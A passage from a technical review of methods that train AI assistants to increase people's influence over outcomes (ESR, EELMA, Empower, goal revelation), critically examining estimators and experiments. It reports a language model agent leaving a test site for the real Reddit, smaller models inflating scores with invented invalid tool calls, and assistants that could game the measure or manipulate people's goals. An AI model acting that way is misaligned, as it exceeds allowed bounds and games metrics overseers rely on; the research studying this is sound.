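where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. The theorem has four assumptions. The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). Their possible rewards are spread uniformly, so no state is a likelier goal than any other. Every state is reachable eventually. And γ is close enough to 1, which means a long horizon. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the same bound to language models.

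The theorem gives a lower bound on the average reward over all possible goals, but no guarantee for a particular person's goal. The assistant can also raise this bound while the actual reward falls. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might interfere with that decision.

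The theorem's long-horizon assumption is a significant restriction. As γ approaches 1, the direct effects of a single action fade, and in the proof the action still carries information about the distant future only because it reveals what the person is trying to achieve. In this limit, effective empowerment therefore reflects the person's intentions more than the immediate consequences of their actions. The assistant in the gridworld experiments, however, used γ = 0.9.

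Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on average reward that doesn't require a long horizon or a Boltzmann-rational person. In a discrete world, they give each state an independent random reward with a mean of zero and let the agent choose its best skill once it knows the rewards. The agent's average reward is then at least about half the mutual information in nats. They also show that this bound can't be used to rank states. From one of their starting states, an agent can reliably reach either of two end states. From another, it can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one. The first starting state has higher mutual information but a lower average reward. If rewards vary mainly in ways that the skills don't control, even arbitrarily high mutual information can help the agent very little.

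The discount γ also affects which places count as empowering. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment, including the maximisation, for a small grid whose two halves meet at an opening in the corner. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half when γ = 0.5, and at the opening when γ = 0.95.

### Tests with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first used the block-moving task from Du and colleagues, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks and 20 training runs. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With 5 or more, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and reward inference, which works out a reward function from the person's behaviour, also failed on all but the easiest version.

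The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The "person" was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The figures are average rewards.

| Layout | ESR | Random assistant | Reward inference | AvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 69.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

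ESR came first in every layout. The established methods never clearly beat the random assistant, so the random assistant is the comparison that matters. ESR beat it by 32% in Cramped Room, 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in Coordination Ring, though the Coordination Ring averages come from only five runs. In one Coordination Ring episode, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead in this way increases the effect of the person's own action.

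These results don't show that ESR estimates empowerment more accurately than AvE does, because the two methods also measure different things. AvE rewards the spread of outcomes from random rollouts, while ESR rewards the influence of what the person actually does. A fairer test of the estimator would train one assistant on ESR's estimate and another on exact values of the same quantity. Exact values could be computed for a five-by-five grid with two blocks, which has only 6,900 arrangements of person and blocks. Myers and colleagues instead report that, with five blocks, the estimate soon became positive and stayed positive.

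In one further experiment, an assistant that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse than one that looked ahead. In another, leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks also hurt performance, most of all in the crowded grids. The theory doesn't require the action, but Myers and colleagues suspect that including it reduces noise in the estimate.

Each experiment simulated one assistant and one user, and no real people took part. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that assistants trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's effective empowerment.

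### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE can also produce an estimate of mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prove that the average of

log [e^(score of the true pair) / average of e^(score) over the batch]

is a lower bound. The fraction can't exceed the batch size N, so the bound can't exceed log N. With a batch of 256 it stops at 8 bits, however much information there is.

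ESR's reward has no 8-bit ceiling, because ESR uses the scores directly instead of the bound. Poole and colleagues note that the best score doesn't depend on the batch size, so a small batch can still teach it, and only the bound needs a large one. A ceiling would matter because each of ESR's scores includes what the present state reveals about the future, as well as what the person's move conveys. A person with five possible moves can convey at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with one of them, but in a building with 1,000 rooms whose occupants rarely move, knowing the present room gives almost 10 bits. The scores may still be hard to learn, because nearly all the false futures in a batch would come from other rooms, and a network can reject those without using the person's move.

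Even with larger batches, guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information remain limited. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples and is right with 99% confidence for every possible distribution, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is because, as in the birthday paradox, N samples from far more than N² equally likely values will probably contain no repeats, so they look the same whether there are N³ values or infinitely many. A million samples allow a bound of at most 47 bits, which is plenty for one step by one person but could be too little for long sequences of actions.

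ESR's estimate has no such guarantee at any size, because a difference between two learned scores isn't a bound. Suppose the person's action changes nothing in some state, and both scores should average 5 bits. If the network that sees the action has learned all 5 bits and the other has learned only 4, the assistant credits the person with 1 bit of influence that they don't have. ESR can therefore overestimate the person's influence in a state, which the decoder in Mohamed and Rezende's bound can't do on average. The overestimate gives ESR's assistant an incentive to steer the person to that state. Further training should shrink the error, but only after the assistant has visited such states.

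An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose one, the difference between two entropy estimates, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In their synthetic tests, it was more accurate than the established lower bounds. They could check this because they knew the true value, which an assistant in a kitchen would not know.

### Learning from records without sampled futures

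ESR's training pairs come from what happened after each recorded moment, so they can only describe the behaviour in the record. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, replace these sampled futures with temporal-difference backups, which build long-range predictions out of single steps. Their method estimates empowerment with the maximisation included. The rule for a skill z is

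p(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · 1[s⁺ = s] + γ · E[p(s⁺ | s′)],

where s′ is the next state, 1[s⁺ = s] is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and the agent follows z after its first action. If one record goes from the bedroom to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the rule gives the garden a positive probability from the bedroom, even though nobody has made the whole trip.

Garg and colleagues use these predictions to train a policy with 50 skills that lead to futures as easy to tell apart as possible. A penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. They also add a little noise to the actions so that, as in SEE, tiny differences between skills don't count.

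For a simulated four-legged robot, the estimate peaked beside a ball that the robot could kick and at the junctions of a maze. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it fell sharply at the teleporter entrances. Garg and colleagues compared it with four older approaches adapted to recorded data, one of which uses the same three kinds of representation as ESR. They judged that one reasonable but noisy, with only the coarser trends visible, and judged that the other three failed. Exact values aren't available in these environments, so they compared maps of the estimates by eye. The contrastive method also measured a different quantity, the influence of single actions under the recorded behaviour, so the maps don't establish that backups are better than contrastive learning at estimating the same quantity.

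The estimate was useful for exploration, its intended purpose. When used as an exploration bonus for agents looking for distant goals, it improved on a standard method in five of nine combinations of task and data and did not hurt performance in the other four.

Such a method could be useful for assistance because it could estimate what a person is able to do without asking them to try it. Garg and colleagues didn't test this, and one of their failures resembles the case of the predictable person. In one set of records, the robot near the ball was nearly always dribbling it. When the penalty for departing from the records was ten times its usual strength, every skill turned into dribbling, and the estimate dipped where the ball was. With the usual penalty, it peaked there again. Backups can join recorded steps in new orders, but if the person has never put the lever down, the records contain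 no other steps to join.

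## Estimating empowerment from text, and when a high estimate misleads

Many people now work with AI systems through text, such as web pages, error messages and program code. Text makes empowerment harder to estimate because one situation can have many descriptions. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner introduce EELMA, an estimator that works on text. They use it to evaluate language models, so it measures the effective empowerment of the model rather than of a person it is helping. An assistant that worked through text would need a similar estimator.

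### One state, many sentences

An estimator that counts distinct descriptions would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they describe the same position. If every description of the present in a log is unique, each appears with only one action. The description then determines the action, and the mutual information computed from the counts is 0. If the present is always described the same way but every description of the future is unique, each future follows only one recorded action. The estimate then implies that the agent has full control, even over a door that opens at random.

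EELMA first runs each piece of text through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. A smaller network compresses each list to 32 numbers. Like ESR, EELMA then learns one InfoNCE score that includes the action and one that leaves it out, and averages the difference between them. A description doesn't have to recur word for word, as long as the encoder places it near other descriptions of the same state.

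Song and colleagues tested this on text versions of two games, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Language models played 800 games. The software also recorded the underlying states, so the researchers could calculate reference values by counting them. EELMA's ranking of the states had a Spearman correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the reference ranking, where 1 means complete agreement. Then a small language model reworded every observation. All the figures below are in bits.

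| Method | Grid: typical error | Grid: mean estimate | Hanoi: typical error | Hanoi: mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | – | 0.134 | – | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |

In the grid, EELMA worked well on the reworded text, but counting did not. In Hanoi, EELMA's mean estimate fell to less than a tenth of the reference value, an average error of 0.27 bits. This is hard to reconcile with the root-mean-square error of 0.127, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error over the same states. The 0.127 must come from a different weighting of the states or a different run. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EELMA did worse on Hanoi and suspect that the rewording lost information. One reworded observation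 lists the four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

### Offsets that need not cancel

As with ESR, each of EELMA's two scores can contain an offset. If o is the present text, a the action and o⁺ the future text, subtracting the scores gives

log [P(o⁺ | o, a) / P(o⁺ | o)] + C₁(o, a) − C₂(o).

Myers and colleagues train ESR in both directions, so it has constants where EELMA has C₁ and C₂. EELMA's published objective runs only from present to future, and nothing in it forces C₁ and C₂ to be equal.

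With this objective, the leftover terms don't have to vanish at the optimum, even as the batch grows. An offset multiplies the numerator and denominator of InfoNCE's fraction by the same factor, so it cancels at any batch size, and a network with large offsets does just as well as one with none. Song and colleagues instead attribute the leftover terms to finite batches and imperfect training, and write that both terms vanish at the optimum as the batch grows. Training in both directions would be a better remedy than a larger batch.

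If C₁ is −0.2 bits and C₂ is 0.1 bits, an action that changes nothing gets an estimate of −0.3 bits, although its true value is 0. Negative estimates appeared when Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Valid entries averaged 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits.

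The researchers see this as evidence that EELMA can detect when an agent gains access to something important. The difference is in the right direction, and for passwords it was statistically significant. But C₁ depends on the action, so some of the difference could be offset rather than influence. Even an exact score would measure how far the futures after an action depart from what usually follows, rather than access, so a wrong password that locked the agent out for good could also score highly.

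### When influence tracks success

If effective empowerment reflects general ability, as the theorem linking it to average reward suggests, then better agents should have higher estimates. Song and colleagues checked this on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on copies of real websites. They compared four language models, giving a smaller reward for a success the more steps it took. On three of the four sites (GitLab, Reddit and the shop's administration pages), they report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and this reward.

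These can't all be rank correlations between the four models' averages, because on both GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had a lower estimate. With four models, one such reversal limits Spearman's correlation to 0.8. The fourth site, the shop itself, showed no clear relationship between estimate and reward. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck there.

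Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site gives a correlation of only 0.39, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). Simpler measures had weaker correlations, such as 0.16 for the variety of pages visited. The pooled figure matters more for an assistant than the single-site figures because an assistant has to compare situations that have little in common.

One failure was on Reddit tasks, where the model Qwen2.5-32B had a high estimate but did poorly. It left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, often for the real Reddit. Another failure was on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents use software tools. In its airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen had higher estimates and did better. In its retail tasks, where all three versions succeeded at most 7% of the time, smaller versions had higher estimates. The smaller versions made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced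 many different error messages.

A better estimator wouldn't fix either problem, because a model that opens the real Reddit does control which page it sees, and an error message that varies with the call does carry information about the call. By the same logic, an assistant could raise a person's measured influence by repeating back whatever they type.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* takes a much simpler approach. Evan Ellis and colleagues wanted a coding assistant that writes the routine parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, Empower, prepares the training examples like this:

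1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that actually came next, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold in bits.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the product of the token probabilities has to stay above 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.27, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

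The entropy of the programmer's next token is an upper bound on their empowerment. The mutual information between the next token and the future text is H(next token) − H(next token | future), which can't exceed H(next token). Empower estimates this entropy from a single example, as −log₂ of the probability of the token the programmer wrote. If a token is almost certain, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. This holds only if the language model's probabilities match the programmer's. If the model assigns a token high probability but the programmer has something unusual in mind, the bound is wrong in a case where the programmer most needs to decide.

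A high bound is much weaker evidence. If a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "result", the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even choice between two algorithms. Ellis and colleagues define the state as the program's text, so the name has 1 bit of influence on the future state, but it has no influence on what the program does. The threshold can also stop the assistant where there is no decision at all, since forty tokens that each contribute 0.1 bits add up to 4 bits, enough to reach a 4-bit threshold.

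In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a small Llama model trained with Empower at η = 4, which lets the total probability fall to 1 in 16. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
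|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was significant (p = 0.015, one-sided test), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). Ellis and colleagues also found a significant difference in acceptance (p = 0.0002), but that p-value matches a test that treats thousands of suggestions to the same 18 people as independent. The result for deletions depends on how deletions are measured. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from its rival.

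People clearly preferred the Empower assistant, but it made fewer and shorter suggestions, and either difference could explain the preference. An assistant with a 10-token limit would have been a fairer comparison, but Ellis and colleagues tested one only with simulated programmers, on 554 competition problems. When the model Gemma played the programmer, it accepted 67.0% of the Llama assistant's suggestions with Empower and 64.9% with the 10-token limit, but solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and 6.4% with the limit. Brevity alone doesn't explain that gap in problems solved. With a different simulated programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the gap was smaller (21.8% and 19.8%) and within the margin of error.

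None of these comparisons separates empowerment from confidence, because Empower is a rule about confidence. A test could separate them by comparing an assistant that stops before any unpredictable token with one that stops only before choices that change what the program does.

### What a perfect estimate would miss

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how influence relates to getting what one wants. In their model, a person has one of several equally likely goals and the assistant doesn't know which. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the states that follow, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that

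floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence of the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

If people usually attain their goals and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome, which sets a minimum for goal revelation. For two goals that a person attains 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The next step holds because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of behaving, including the person's own.

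The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and an assistant can either unlock the rooms or connect a panel of ten switches that do nothing useful, but not both. If the person has time to set all ten switches, the panel offers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits, while the rooms offer four outcomes, or 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore connects the panel and leaves the person locked out of every room.

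Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a version with seven switches and three time steps. In each step the person can flip one switch or wait, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Unlocking the four rooms gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, because the person can enter any room at any of three times, or never. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake. Someone who cares only about the rooms would never touch the switches, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits with the panel and 2 bits with the rooms unlocked. But it shares a different weakness with every measure based only on mutual information. If someone rewires the controls so that each button opens the wrong room, the buttons carry as much information as before, but the person pressing them always ends up in the wrong place. The proof assumes that people keep pressing the same buttons,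 though in practice they would learn the new wiring unless it kept changing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and computed empowerment exactly. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation, compared with the 2% expected by chance. However, every outcome in these simulations was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to distract the assistant.

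### Measuring goals instead

The goal-attainment measure that Heitzig and Potham propose handles the switches correctly, giving four unlocked rooms a score of 2 bits and the panel the lowest possible score. The assistant can use this measure without knowing the person's actual goal, but it needs a list of possible goals, a model of what the person would do if they had each one, and a model of how the world responds.

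The score depends mostly on which goals are on the list. If the list included all 1,024 arrangements of the switches, the panel would again score about 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that when every outcome of a single choice counts as a goal and the person is fully rational, one version of their measure is at least as large as the channel capacity. They suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising such a measure could manipulate the choice of goals, a problem they address in a separate manuscript.

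The model of the person is also hard to check, because it describes what they would do in pursuit of goals they may never have had, which logs of behaviour don't directly record. Heitzig and Potham leave estimation in large environments to a companion paper, so their measure doesn't yet have a tested estimator like ESR or EELMA.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that requires only records. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would do so by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 90% against 25% by chance means goal revelation is at least 1.37 of the possible 2 bits. Someone has to label which goal each person was pursuing and check that success is above chance, since an assistant that reliably thwarted people would also produce a positive bound. They recommend using the bound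 for monitoring but not as a reward, because training on it would corrupt the measure.

A measure of one person's power also leaves out everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a bystander lost effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Heitzig and Potham's full objective includes everyone the assistant affects and gives the most weight to those with the least power.
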